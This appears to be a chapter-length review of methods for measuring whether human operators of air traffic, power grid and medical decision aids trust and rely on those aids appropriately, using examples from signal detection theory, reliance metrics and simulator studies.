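A trust rating on a 7-point scale doesn't show how often an operator expects the system to be right, so it can't be compared directly with the system's reliability. Suppose a controller rates her trust in the tool at 5 out of 7, and the tool is right 90% of the time. Dividing 5 by 7 gives 71%, and counting steps up from the bottom of the scale gives 4 out of 6, or 67%, but neither figure means that she expects the tool to be right that often. She may consider 5 a generous mark for any software, and a colleague with the same opinion of the tool may give it a 6.

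It is also unclear what trust rating a tool that is 90% reliable should get. If its errors waste a little fuel, a 6 might be reasonable, but if one in ten of its suggestions would bring two aircraft dangerously close, even a 3 might be too high.

Researchers can avoid the problem by asking the controller for a percentage: "Of the next 100 conflict warnings, how many do you expect to be real?" If she says 80 and the true figure is 90, she underestimates the tool by 10 points. The question has to be this precise because a tool can give many false warnings but miss almost no conflicts. Researchers need a separate question to learn what she thinks about missed conflicts.

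The system's measured reliability is also an estimate. If the tool was right in 180 of 200 recorded cases, the 95% interval around its 90% reliability runs from about 86% to 94%, so a controller who guesses 87% is not necessarily wrong.

People's estimates of a system's reliability measure its perceived trustworthiness, but people may not act on those estimates. Mehrotra and colleagues report that, in Bauhs and Cooke's experiment, information about an expert system helped people judge its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice.

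Asking people whether their trust is at the right level is even less informative. Rehman (2026), in *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, surveyed 342 AI users in South Korea, each about a system of their choice. The survey measured calibration by asking whether their trust matched the system's performance and whether they could tell when to trust it. People who trusted their system more also tended to consider themselves better calibrated (a standardised coefficient of 0.63). We would expect the same answers from people who trusted a poor system too much, because they don't know it is poor. Rehman notes that perceived calibration may differ from actual calibration, and that testing actual calibration requires independent evidence of the system's performance.

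Researchers can also change the system's reliability and see whether trust ratings follow, which doesn't require measuring trust and reliability on a common scale. If a controller's rating falls from 5.5 to 4 when the tool's reliability falls from 95% to 75%, her trust has some resolution, though researchers still can't tell whether 5.5 was too high. If her rating stays the same, they also need to check that she had a chance to notice the change. The people judging coloured squares in Holland and colleagues' experiment had little chance to do so.

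In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) conclude from earlier research that people rely more on diagnostic aids as the aids become more reliable, but that this reliance falls further short of the best level.

### Two operators who accept nine recommendations in ten

Researchers can also compare how often people accept a system's recommendations with how often the recommendations are correct. Pharmer and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which students used an aid to steer a simulated ship clear of another ship. The aid was right 87% of the time, but the students followed it only 71% of the time, which suggests that they relied on it too little.

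This overall figure obscures a difference between right and left turns. The students had learned a rule of navigation that favours turning right to pass behind the other ship. They turned right 89% of the time, as the rule required, but followed the aid only 63% of the time when it recommended turning left. Rejecting the aid in favour of the rule led to much closer passes. The students needed to know when the rule was a poor guide, which a general message to trust the aid more would not have told them.

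An invented example shows how much an acceptance rate can leave out. A tool makes 200 recommendations, of which 180 are correct and 20 are wrong. Each case has only two options, so rejecting a wrong recommendation always leads to the right decision. The table compares operators A and B, who both see all 200 recommendations, with someone who accepts everything and someone who accepts 90% at random.

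| | Operator A | Operator B | Accepts everything | Accepts 90% at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations accepted (of 180) | 171 | 176 | 180 | 162 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted (of 20) | 12 | 2 | 20 | 18 |
| Share of all recommendations accepted | 91.5% | 89% | 100% | 90% |
| Mistakes | 21 | 6 | 20 | 36 |

Operators A and B both look well calibrated because they accept about 90% of the recommendations from a tool that is right 90% of the time, but A makes 21 mistakes and B makes 6. A rejects 9 correct recommendations and accepts 12 wrong ones, which is one more mistake than A would have made by accepting everything.

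The person who accepts 90% at random matches the tool's reliability exactly and does worst. Matching is therefore the wrong target for someone who can't tell good recommendations from bad. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) make a related distinction in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* between random errors, which follow no pattern a person could recognise, and systematic ones. If all of a system's errors are random, the best policy is to follow it every time if it does better than the person on average, and never if it does worse. Judging case by case helps only if some of the errors are systematic.

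The comparison between A and someone who accepts everything depends on counting all mistakes equally. A catches 8 wrong recommendations but also rejects 9 correct ones. If accepting a wrong recommendation does at least 13% more harm than rejecting a correct one, A does better than someone who accepts everything. In air traffic control, a wrong acceptance could cause a collision, while a wrong rejection might only delay an aircraft, so A's caution is easily worthwhile.

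Some studies combine accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice into one score for appropriate reliance. A scores 89.5%, while the person who accepts everything scores 90% without ever catching an error. The score can also rise without anyone getting better at catching errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* warns more generally against confusing how people rely on a system with how good their decisions are.

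### How well can operators tell good recommendations from bad?

Case-level discrimination is accepting a system's correct outputs and rejecting its wrong ones. Researchers often measure it with signal detection theory, which separates how well an operator can tell correct outputs from wrong ones and how readily she accepts outputs in general.

The theory assumes that each recommendation gives the operator an impression of how sound it is. Correct recommendations look sounder on average, but both groups vary, so some wrong ones look better than some correct ones. The operator accepts a recommendation if it looks sounder than some cut-off. Sensitivity, written *d′* ("d-prime"), is the distance between the averages of the two groups, in standard deviations:

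*d′* = *z*(share of correct recommendations accepted) − *z*(share of wrong recommendations accepted)

Here *z* converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. For the two operators:

A: *z*(171/180) − *z*(12/20) = 1.64 − 0.25 ≈ 1.4

B: *z*(176/180) − *z*(2/20) = 2.01 − (−1.28) ≈ 3.3

An operator who can't tell correct recommendations from wrong ones has a *d′* of 0, however many she accepts. A's *d′* of 1.4 means that A would pick out the correct recommendation about 84% of the time if shown one correct and one wrong side by side. B would do so about 99% of the time.

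The cut-off has its own measure, the criterion:

*c* = −½ × [*z*(share of correct accepted) + *z*(share of wrong accepted)]

A negative *c* means the operator leans towards accepting. The value of *c* is −0.95 for A and −0.36 for B. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies the same formulas to people checking AI-assisted work, but counts the errors they correct as hits. This gives the same *d′* but reverses the sign of *c*, so the meaning of a negative *c* depends on which convention a study uses.

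Leaning towards acceptance can be reasonable. If a tool is right nine times out of ten and both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, an operator should reject a recommendation only when it looks at least nine times as typical of wrong recommendations as of correct ones. If accepting a wrong recommendation does nine times as much harm as rejecting a correct one, she should reject it whenever it looks more typical of wrong recommendations than of correct ones. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* accordingly defines over-reliance as using a criterion for acceptance that is too lenient for the stakes.

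These measures depend heavily on how the operator responds to a few wrong recommendations. If B had accepted one wrong recommendation instead of two, *d′* would have been 3.7, and with three it would have been 3.0. With none it would have been infinite, because *z* is not finite at 0% or 100%. A common correction adds 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total, so 0 out of 20 becomes 0.5 out of 21. This keeps *d′* finite, but it doesn't make up for having too few failures to score.

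### Does it help to show the system's confidence?

An operator who knows only that a tool is right 90% of the time has little basis for judging a particular recommendation. McGuirl and Sarter, in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, saw this as one reason why operators follow aids at the wrong times. They gave pilots an aid for handling in-flight icing that continually displayed the system's confidence in itself. According to a later summary, these pilots were less prone to follow the aid uncritically than pilots who knew only its overall reliability. However, many rejected all low-confidence advice, even though some of it was correct.

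The later summary comes from *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), which tested the idea with a realistic control task and many more decisions. 131 students each completed 200 missions, choosing which of two uninhabited vehicles to send. An aid recommended one and was right 75% of the time. The students had up to 25 seconds to decide, and then learned whether they and the aid had been right.

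About half of the students also saw whether the aid was "somewhat" or "highly" confident. They had learned in training that these labels meant 60% and 90%, and the labels were accurate.

| | Aid "somewhat" confident | Aid "highly" confident |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations that were correct | 60% | 90% |
| Correct recommendations accepted | 87% | 91% |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 74% | 64% |
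| Sensitivity (*d′*) | 1.87 | 1.80 |
| Criterion (*c*) | −0.23 | −0.53 |
| Average time for a correct decision | 12.0 seconds | 10.3 seconds |

The labels changed how readily students accepted recommendations from one mission to the next. When the aid's confidence was high, students accepted more of both its correct and its wrong advice, but their sensitivity (*d′*) did not change significantly. The labels did not improve sensitivity overall either, as the average *d′* was 1.98 for students who saw them and 1.99 for those who did not.

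The students' acceptance rates closely matched the system's reliability, but most of this pattern doesn't depend on the labels. From the figures in the table, students accepted about 86% of recommendations when 90% were correct and 63% when 60% were correct. People who can partly tell good advice from bad will accept more of it when more of it is good. If the students without labels had applied their average acceptance rates for correct and incorrect recommendations to the same two sets of missions, they would have accepted about 82% and 64%.

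The labels contained useful information, because the aid marked 60% of its correct recommendations as high-confidence and only 20% of its wrong ones. Students seem mainly to have used the labels to decide when to be more lenient, though they might have made fewer mistakes by combining them with their own checks. Pharmer and colleagues, who used simulated ships, also found no benefit from showing an aid's confidence.

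A fuller explanation worked better. When Tatasciore and colleagues' display showed how the aid had calculated its recommendation, students' average sensitivity (*d′*) rose from 1.81 to 2.15. They accepted more of the correct advice but rejected almost the same share of the wrong advice (73% compared with 72%). An organisation that mainly wants operators to catch errors should therefore look at the acceptance and rejection rates as well as *d′*.

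### What would the operator have decided without the tool?

Operator A accepted 171 of the 180 correct recommendations, but may have reached many of the same decisions without the tool. Suppose that A gave an answer before seeing each recommendation, as people do in studies of switch rates:

| A's first answer | Recommendation | Cases | Cases in which A's final decision followed the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
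| Correct | Correct | 162 | 162 |
| Wrong | Correct | 18 | 9 |
| Correct | Wrong | 12 | 4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 8 | 8 |

Schemmer and colleagues use only the cases in which the person and the system disagree, as the switch rate does, but calculate separate measures for correct and wrong advice:

relative AI reliance = wrong first answers that the person changed to follow correct advice / all wrong first answers that met correct advice

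relative self-reliance = correct first answers that the person kept despite wrong advice / all correct first answers that met wrong advice

Both measures would be 100% for a perfect decision-maker. A's relative AI reliance is 9/18, or 50%, well below the 95% of all correct recommendations that A accepted. A's relative self-reliance is 8/12, or 67%. A accepted 12 wrong recommendations but would have made 8 of those mistakes anyway, so the tool misled A only 4 times.

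A's sensitivity (*d′*) is also lower in the 30 cases where A and the tool disagreed, at 0.43 compared with 1.4 for all 200 cases. Most of A's apparent skill at judging recommendations therefore came from skill at the task itself.

People show a similar weakness in real decisions. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) combines more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting lesions during colonoscopies and detecting fake videos. When the AI's advice was correct and contradicted people's first answers, they adopted it 34% of the time. When it was wrong and contradicted their correct first answers, they kept those answers 80% of the time. These two averages imply a *d′* of about 0.43, the same as A's. Berger and colleagues conclude that people don't distinguish correct from incorrect advice well enough, and also rely on advice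 too little.

Asking operators to answer first, however, changes the task. A controller who has to solve each conflict before she sees the tool's suggestion saves no effort and can use the tool only as a second opinion. She may also be more reluctant to switch because she has her own decision to defend. In Berger and colleagues' data, other people who judged the same cases independently reached the AI's correct answer 71% of the time. People who had already disagreed with that answer switched to it about half as often. Commitment to their first answer might explain part of this gap, but so might the misunderstanding that led them to it.

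In an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, people predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Those who made a prediction before seeing the AI's recommendation were about as accurate as those who saw the case and the recommendation together. That is reassuring, but the participants were online and did not face the time pressure of a control room. Researchers could instead have controllers handle all the cases alone in one session and then repeat them with the tool, although the controllers might remember some of their earlier answers.

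### Too much reliance or too little information?

Schemmer and colleagues count reliance as appropriate only if the person and the system together do better than either would alone. Operator A falls just short of this. Out of 200 cases, A's first answers were right in 174 and the tool was right in 180. A's final decisions were right in 179, one fewer than the tool alone.

A accepted 12 wrong recommendations and rejected only 9 correct ones, so by the usual count A relies on the tool too much. But A would have done slightly better by accepting every recommendation, which suggests too little reliance. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue that such contradictions come from defining appropriate reliance as accepting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice. That definition combines how often a person follows the system with how well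 she chooses when to follow it.

Guo and colleagues separate the two by comparing the person with an ideal decision-maker, who sees the same case, the person's first answer and the system's recommendation, and chooses whichever answer is more likely to be right. For simplicity, suppose that the information on A's screen was enough to show which answer was right whenever A and the tool disagreed. The ideal decision-maker would then be right in 192 cases, because A and the tool were both wrong in the other 8.

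The ideal decision-maker would follow the tool in 18 of the 30 disagreements. A followed it in only 13, so A relied on it too little. If the ideal decision-maker could also follow the tool only 13 times, but could choose which 13, she would miss 5 of its correct recommendations and be right in 187 cases. A was right in only 179 because A chose poorly when to follow the tool.

A's 21 mistakes therefore have three sources:

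- 8 were unavoidable for anyone choosing between A's answer and the tool's.
- 5 came from following the tool too seldom.
- 8 came from following it in the wrong cases.

Guo and colleagues express the avoidable losses as shares of what the ideal decision-maker gains over the better of two simple policies, always following the system or always following the person. Here always following the tool gives 180 correct decisions, so the possible gain is 12:

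reliance loss = (192 − 187) / 12 ≈ 0.42

discrimination loss = (187 − 179) / 12 ≈ 0.67

The losses add up to more than 1 because A did worse than the simple policy. For tasks where some errors matter far more than others, researchers can replace the number of correct decisions with a score that gives more weight to dangerous mistakes.

Better information about a tool's overall accuracy might reduce reliance loss, while reducing discrimination loss calls for helping operators recognise the cases where the tool is weak. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people answered law school admission questions with AI advice. In the reanalysis, most of the loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions. People also followed it more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this reduced their performance very little. Bansal and colleagues had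 suspected that explanations did not improve performance because the explanations made people rely on the AI too much.

The method can also reveal a badly designed experiment. In a study of fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than people that even an ideal decision-maker gained only slightly from considering the human answers as well. Participants had almost no chance to show that they could improve on the AI, however well they judged its advice.

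The main difficulty is deciding what the ideal decision-maker could have known. If every case is different, researchers looking back at the results can always find a rule that would have picked the right answer each time. This makes the benchmark too demanding, as it would be for A if some of the tool's errors were undetectable. Guo and colleagues therefore also calculated a more cautious benchmark by grouping similar cases, and reached the same conclusions. An air traffic organisation could ask experienced controllers which errors were detectable from the information on screen.

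### What do studies measure?

Mehrotra and colleagues reviewed studies from 2012 to mid-2022 and found no single definition of appropriate trust. They also complain that researchers confuse appropriate trust with appropriate reliance.

Studies that focus on behaviour still measure appropriate reliance in different ways. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 such experiments and found three approaches. Ten experiments counted every acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance and every rejection of correct advice as under-reliance. Ten used Schemmer and colleagues' approach. The other two classified decisions by whether the technology's influence was beneficial or harmful.

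The same decision can get a different label under each approach. Suppose a controller's first answer is wrong, the tool makes the same mistake, and she sticks with it. Under the first approach this is over-reliance, but Schemmer and colleagues leave it out because the tool didn't change her mind. If she instead switches from a wrong answer to the tool's correct one, this is a success under the first two approaches but "beneficial over-reliance" under the third. Over-reliance rates from different studies may therefore measure different things.

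The most common measure was the accuracy of final decisions, which 16 of the 22 experiments reported. Thirteen reported over-reliance but only eight reported under-reliance, so the harm from ignoring good advice gets less attention. In 20 experiments, participants were asked for an answer before they saw the advice.

Researchers can also make a system seem less reliable than it is to collect enough errors. Schemmer and colleagues tested their measures with 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Their AI was right 86% of the time, but they chose each person's 16 reviews so that half of its advice was wrong. The results therefore describe reliance on a system that is no better than chance, and people might check the real system's advice less carefully once they got used to it being right.

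Twenty of the 22 experiments used lay people, often on tasks unrelated to their expertise. A controller who has used a tool for years might do better, because she has had time to learn its systematic errors. But the reluctance to adopt correct advice appeared in all ten of Berger and colleagues' datasets, including those from dermatologists and from doctors with at least five years' experience of colonoscopies. Expertise in the task alone does not seem to make people good judges of a system's advice.

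## How can trust be tested when the system almost never fails?

An operator can show that she catches wrong recommendations only if she receives some. Suppose a conflict tool is right 99.9% of the time and a controller works through 500 of its recommendations in a trial. She will receive half a wrong recommendation on average, with a 61% chance of receiving none and a 30% chance of receiving exactly one. If there are none, a controller who studies every recommendation and a colleague who accepts them all unread will leave the same record of 500 correct recommendations accepted.

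Researchers who wait for errors to occur would need about 20,000 recommendations to see 20 of them. At 100 recommendations a shift, that would take one controller 200 shifts, or roughly a year's work, and the developers may well have changed the tool by then.

### What a clean record proves

Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three for records without failures. If a tool's failure rate is *p* and its failures are independent, the chance of *n* correct outputs in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The rule finds the failure rate at which such a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

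(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

After n correct outputs in a row, the 95% upper limit on a tool's failure rate is about 3/n, where the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is close to −3. A run of 300 correct outputs is therefore compatible with a failure rate of up to 1%, ten times that of a tool that is right 99.9% of the time. Supporting the 99.9% figure at the same confidence level requires 3,000 outputs without a failure, or about 4,700 if one is wrong.

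The same arithmetic applies to the operator. A controller who catches all ten errors in a test might still miss up to 26% of such errors in the long run. The shortcut gives 30% because it is slightly too high for small samples. She would have to catch about 60 errors in a row to bring that upper limit down to 5%.

### Complacency and automation bias

People who work with systems that fail once in 10 million hours tend to underestimate the chance of an error, according to *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*. This is to be expected, since 10 million hours is more than 1,100 years of continuous running.

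Complacency is monitoring or checking an automated system too little because one assumes it works. Automation bias is giving a system's advice too much weight relative to other evidence. An operator who accepts a recommendation without looking at anything else shows both, while one who sees that the radar contradicts the tool and follows the tool's advice anyway shows only automation bias.

Manzey and colleagues describe how complacency could build up. Each correct output raises the operator's trust a little, so the operator checks less, and if nothing goes wrong, skipping checks becomes a habit. Failures can break the habit, but a very reliable system almost never fails. De Rooij (2025) opens a dissertation on air traffic control with Hancock's warning that people who rarely have to respond "will rarely respond when required".

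Checking less can also be sensible. If a check takes 45 seconds and one recommendation in 1,000 is wrong, a controller spends 12.5 hours on checks for every error she finds. That is probably worthwhile if the error could cause a collision, but not if it would only waste a little fuel. Researchers therefore need a standard for how much checking the task requires before they can call an operator complacent.

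### What happens when researchers insert failures?

Researchers can make a system fail on purpose and see who notices. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports a test of this kind with 40 people in a desktop flight simulation. Participants tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine watched for system malfunctions, and they had to notice when it missed one. For some participants, the routine detected a constant share of the malfunctions, either high or low, over four 30-minute sessions, while for others the share switched between high and low every ten minutes.

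After about 20 minutes, people using a routine with constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than people using one whose reliability varied. Some of the constant routines were consistently poor, which suggests that steady performance can make people complacent even when it isn't good. A trial in which a tool's quality keeps changing may therefore make operators look more vigilant than they would be with a steady tool.

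When monitoring was participants' only task, they detected failures very efficiently at any level of reliability. The problem seems to arise when people have other things to do. MITRE's *Is Something Wrong?*, a review of research on detecting failures, describes fifteen professional pilots in a landing simulator who took longer to notice failures when they flew by hand than when the automation flew. This may be partly because flying by hand gave them more to do. Automation can improve detection if it leaves people free to watch for failures.

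Manzey and colleagues' first experiment shows that a single failure can reveal a lot. The aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly in a row, then gave a wrong diagnosis, and 18 of the 42 students using it followed that diagnosis. Of the 14 students working without an aid, 13 identified the same fault correctly. Without that comparison, the aided students' mistakes might have shown only that the fault was hard to diagnose.

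Professional controllers are vulnerable too. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, gave experienced controllers a conflict-detection aid in a simulation of "free flight", in which pilots share responsibility for choosing their routes. A reliable aid improved the controllers' performance and reduced their mental workload, but when the aid was inaccurate, they were worse at detecting a particular conflict than without it. One conflict is a narrow basis for a general conclusion, but Rovira and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance*, also found that imperfect automation harmed controllers' performance on their main task. Controllers tended to do worse when the automation missed conflicts than when it gave false alarms, although the difference was marginal.

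An imperfect aid can still be better than none. *Separation Management*, a US Federal Aviation Administration report (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012), includes a later study by Rovira and Parasuraman in its comparison of aided and unaided work. Certified controllers did about half a standard deviation better with an aid that caught every conflict than without one, even though a quarter of its warnings were false. An aid that missed a third of the conflicts made almost no difference.

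*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o or ignore them. Half of the physicians received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

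| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Top diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages include the three cases in which both groups received the same advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the second group got the top diagnosis right in about 62% of the altered cases. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of physicians in each group consulted the chatbot, so the effect on those who read the bad advice was probably larger. The training covered critical evaluation of AI output, but evidently that was not enough. However, no group worked without the chatbot, so the trial can't show whether physicians did worse with bad advice than they would have with none.

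### Why inserted failures are hard to use

In that trial, half of the advice given to the group with altered cases was wrong, and physicians who noticed one error had good reason to suspect the rest. With a system that is nearly always right, they might check less and miss more of its errors. Even one wrong recommendation in 20 is 50 times the error rate of a tool that is right 99.9% of the time. In earlier studies that Manzey and colleagues cite, people who had never seen the aid fail, for instance in training, were more inclined to accept its diagnoses without proper checks. A test with frequent failures therefore measures how operators treat an unreliable system, and they may treat the real one quite differently.

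Researchers can keep failures rare, but the system's first failure can surprise each operator only once. If 20 controllers each face one wrong recommendation and ten catch it, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate is about 27% to 73%. Showing each controller more failures adds data, but the later failures measure something different. In the air traffic simulation in *Mapping the Human Performance Envelope Through Multivariate Information Transfer*, all the malfunctions come in the last eight of 24 minutes. The first can test whether a controller expects the automation to fail, while the later ones are better tests of how she copes once she knows it has failed.

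Participants may also guess when a test is coming. In Manzey and colleagues' second experiment, some students worked for one 30-minute block and others for four, but the researchers told everyone to expect five, so nobody could tell that the session was about to end. The simulation stopped as soon as a student had accepted or rejected the final wrong diagnosis, and the researchers asked which readings the student had checked and what those readings showed. They could then distinguish students who hadn't checked from those who had looked without taking anything in and those who had noticed the contradiction but followed the aid anyway.

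Planting a wrong recommendation in live operations could cause the accident the test is meant to prevent. Even in a simulator, surprise is hard to preserve because controllers share tips with colleagues on their watch, so the second group tested may already have heard about the planted error from the first.

### Other ways to find enough errors

| Method | Source of the errors | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
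| Simulator sessions | Researchers plant errors or replay real ones | Operators may expect a test |
| Near misses | Somebody catches a real error in time | Errors that nobody noticed are missing |
| Conditions that are hard for the system | The system makes more errors there | Operators may behave differently in ordinary conditions |
| Pooling across operators | Many people's normal work contains a few errors each | The result describes the group, not each person |

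Simulator sessions are the only practical way to give every operator the same error, and the traffic can still be realistic. Rein and colleagues describe how engineers tested a conflict probe, a tool that predicts conflicts up to 20 minutes ahead, on recorded flights from the Washington area. Recordings contain few conflicts because controllers have already resolved most of them, so the engineers shifted the recorded tracks in time until enough of them conflicted. This produced about 17,000 encounters between aircraft.

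The probe almost never missed a conflict completely, so the engineers counted late warnings as misses. Researchers who study trust could do the same. If the controller has already spotted the conflict when a late warning comes, she was still looking for conflicts herself. If she reacts only after the warning, she may have been relying on the tool to warn her, though she may also have been busy. Late warnings are much more common than missed conflicts, and researchers can get them from a simulator or a log of normal work.

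Reports of near misses need more caution because they leave out the errors that controllers didn't notice. Suppose a tool makes ten wrong recommendations in a year. Controllers catch and report six, and accept the other four without any harm resulting. Someone who read only the reports would think controllers caught every error, when they caught only 60%. To find the other four, someone has to check the accepted recommendations in the log as well.

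Pooling results across operators avoids some of this delay. If 50 controllers each receive 500 recommendations from a tool that is right 99.9% of the time, they will see about 25 errors between them. If they catch 20, the 95% interval for the group's catch rate is 59% to 93%. But about 30 of the 50 controllers will have seen no errors, so the result can't show whether most people catch most errors or a few people miss nearly all of theirs. The errors also may not be independent. Five wrong recommendations from the same storm provide much less evidence than five unrelated ones.

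### When errors cluster in unusual conditions

A tool's average reliability can be very different from its reliability when it matters. For example, a tool might make ten errors in 10,000 recommendations, with nine of them among the 100 recommendations made in unusual conditions, such as storms.

| Conditions | Recommendations | Errors | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9,900 | 1 | 99.99% |
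| Unusual | 100 | 9 | 91% |
| All | 10,000 | 10 | 99.9% |

A trial of 3,000 recommendations in a calm month would have a 74% chance of finding no errors. If it found none, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 0.1% for the failure rate. That limit applies only to conditions like those in the trial, and in a storm the tool is wrong about one time in eleven.

Clustering also makes testing easier once researchers know where the errors are. In a simulator, 500 recommendations from unusual conditions would contain about 45 natural errors, compared with an average of 0.5 in 500 recommendations drawn from all conditions. The results would show how operators behave in the conditions that produce nine-tenths of the errors. They may not reflect operators' usual behaviour, because operators may check more carefully in a storm than on a quiet afternoon.

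An average also depends on what counts as a case. Suppose a conflict detector gives 90 correct warnings and 60 false ones, misses 10 conflicts, and is correctly silent about 9,840 other pairs of aircraft. It is right 99.3% of the time, but 40% of its warnings are false. If we leave out the correct silences, it is right only 56% of the time. Rein and colleagues had this problem with the real probe. From 12 earlier studies, they estimated that automation starts to help people when it is right about 65% of the time, with a wide 95% interval of 39% to 72%. The probe was above that level when they counted a large set of correct silences and below it when they counted none.

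Engineers may also have good reasons to leave out awkward cases. In a similar analysis of Chicago traffic, they excluded encounters in which an aircraft was well off its assigned route, because the resulting false alarms would have made the probe look worse than it was in normal use. That is reasonable for tuning the software, but controllers need to know that warnings about off-route aircraft are less dependable.

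In the example with ten errors in 10,000 recommendations, a controller who checked 1,000 at random would examine one error on average. If she checked only the 100 made in unusual conditions, she would examine nine. She would need to know which conditions cause trouble, how to recognise them on her screen, and what other information would expose an error. Manzey and colleagues had told their students that the aid was not perfect and that they should check every diagnosis, but many still followed the one that was wrong. Practice with realistic failures in a simulator may work better than a general warning.

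A confidence display can mislead operators who have no way to check the advice. In Spain and Bliss's *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, 41 students looked for targets in radar images that disappeared after one second and could not be viewed again. An aid then displayed its confidence that a target was present. With clear images, students reported a target 77% of the time when the aid displayed 75% confidence and 34% of the time when it displayed 25%, a fairly close match. But when no target was present, they reported one 63% of the time if the aid displayed 75% confidence, compared with 36% without the aid.

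The aid's reputation also mattered. The researchers described it to some students as highly advanced and to others as obsolete. When the images were poor and the aid was 75% confident, students reported a target 85% of the time with the "advanced" aid and 74% with the "obsolete" one. Telling controllers that a tool is right 99.9% of the time could have a similar effect in a storm, when its advice is least reliable and hardest to check.

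## How should a trial of operators' trust be put together?

No single measure shows whether operators trust a system as much as they should. Ratings, logs, eye movements and expert opinions each measure something different, so organisations combine them. They then have to decide which measure matters most and which results should stop a system from going into use.

### AI4REALNET and its 62 indicators

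AI4REALNET is a European project that develops AI systems to help people run power grids, railways and air traffic. It has a budget of about €4 million and runs from October 2023 to March 2027, according to Bessa (2026), in *AINETUS*. The project plans to test its methods on six use cases, using open-source simulators of the three kinds of network.

AI4REALNET's evaluation protocol has 62 indicators and 12 scenarios, according to *Periodic Reporting for period 2* on CORDIS, the EU's public record of the research it funds. Some indicators concern the AI itself, such as its reliability and how well it recovers from simulated cyberattacks or equipment failures. Others concern trust, usability and collaboration. Operators work with InteractiveAI, a screen that shows the state of the network, warnings and suggestions they can adopt. Researchers use it to assess the operators' workload, trust and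 experience. The protocol is also meant to find the best balance between AI and human control in each use case, according to CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*. AI4REALNET's *Evaluation and test protocols* sets out the two validation campaigns that are to produce all the results.

A shared protocol should make it easier to compare grid operators with signallers. But with so many indicators, a few will probably change by chance, so researchers need to choose which ones they will base their conclusions on before they see any results.

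The progress report, which covers the period up to September 2025, gives no results from operators. In February 2026, Bessa still listed integrating the project's software components as a task for April.

### What eight grid operators showed

The project has helped fund one evaluation, involving operators, of a tool already in a control room. The tool, Dutch grid operator TenneT's GridOptions, forecasts overloaded power lines up to 24 hours ahead and proposes ways to reroute the electricity. It shows several plans with their advantages and disadvantages, and the control-room operator chooses one.

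Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, studied all eight senior operators who used the tool. Each operator filled in a trust questionnaire and worked through 11 small tasks in the control room. All eight finished, four without difficulty. The researchers then recorded three operators doing broader tasks, and these three rated their workload and the tool's usability.

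| Measure | Average (0–100) | Operators |
|---|---|---|
| Success in the tasks | 90 | 8 |
| Trust | 69.2 | 8 |
| Usability | 91.7 | 3 |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 0.0 | 3 |

The trust score is not specific to GridOptions, because the questionnaire focused on operators' confidence in AI decision-support tools in general, familiarity with such tools, and willingness to use one every day. The workload score is even harder to use, because the researchers picked two of the three operators for their good performance in the first tasks, and nobody did the same work without the tool. Viebahn and colleagues offer the results as a baseline for future versions, but no later version could improve on a workload score of zero.

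Operators also never received a poor suggestion, as the researchers acknowledge. The study therefore shows that experienced operators found the tool easy to use, but it doesn't show whether they would notice when it was wrong.

The recordings may be more useful than the scores. The researchers had listed twenty steps they expected operators to take, such as opening a detailed table of line loads before and after choosing a plan. The three operators followed these steps almost exactly, but sometimes skipped the final look at a substation drawing because they already knew which switches to change. If researchers repeated the recordings a year later, they could see whether operators had also stopped opening the table of loads, which would mean that the way they verify had changed.

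### Should the measures become one number?

CODA, a European air traffic project, combines its measures into a single index. *Human Machine Performance Envelope* (Bonelli, 2026) describes an index that draws on bodily signals of states such as workload and fatigue, questionnaires on trust and acceptance, and system logs of safety and aircraft paths. The project also considers how to share work between the controller and the AI, for instance by giving the AI particular flights.

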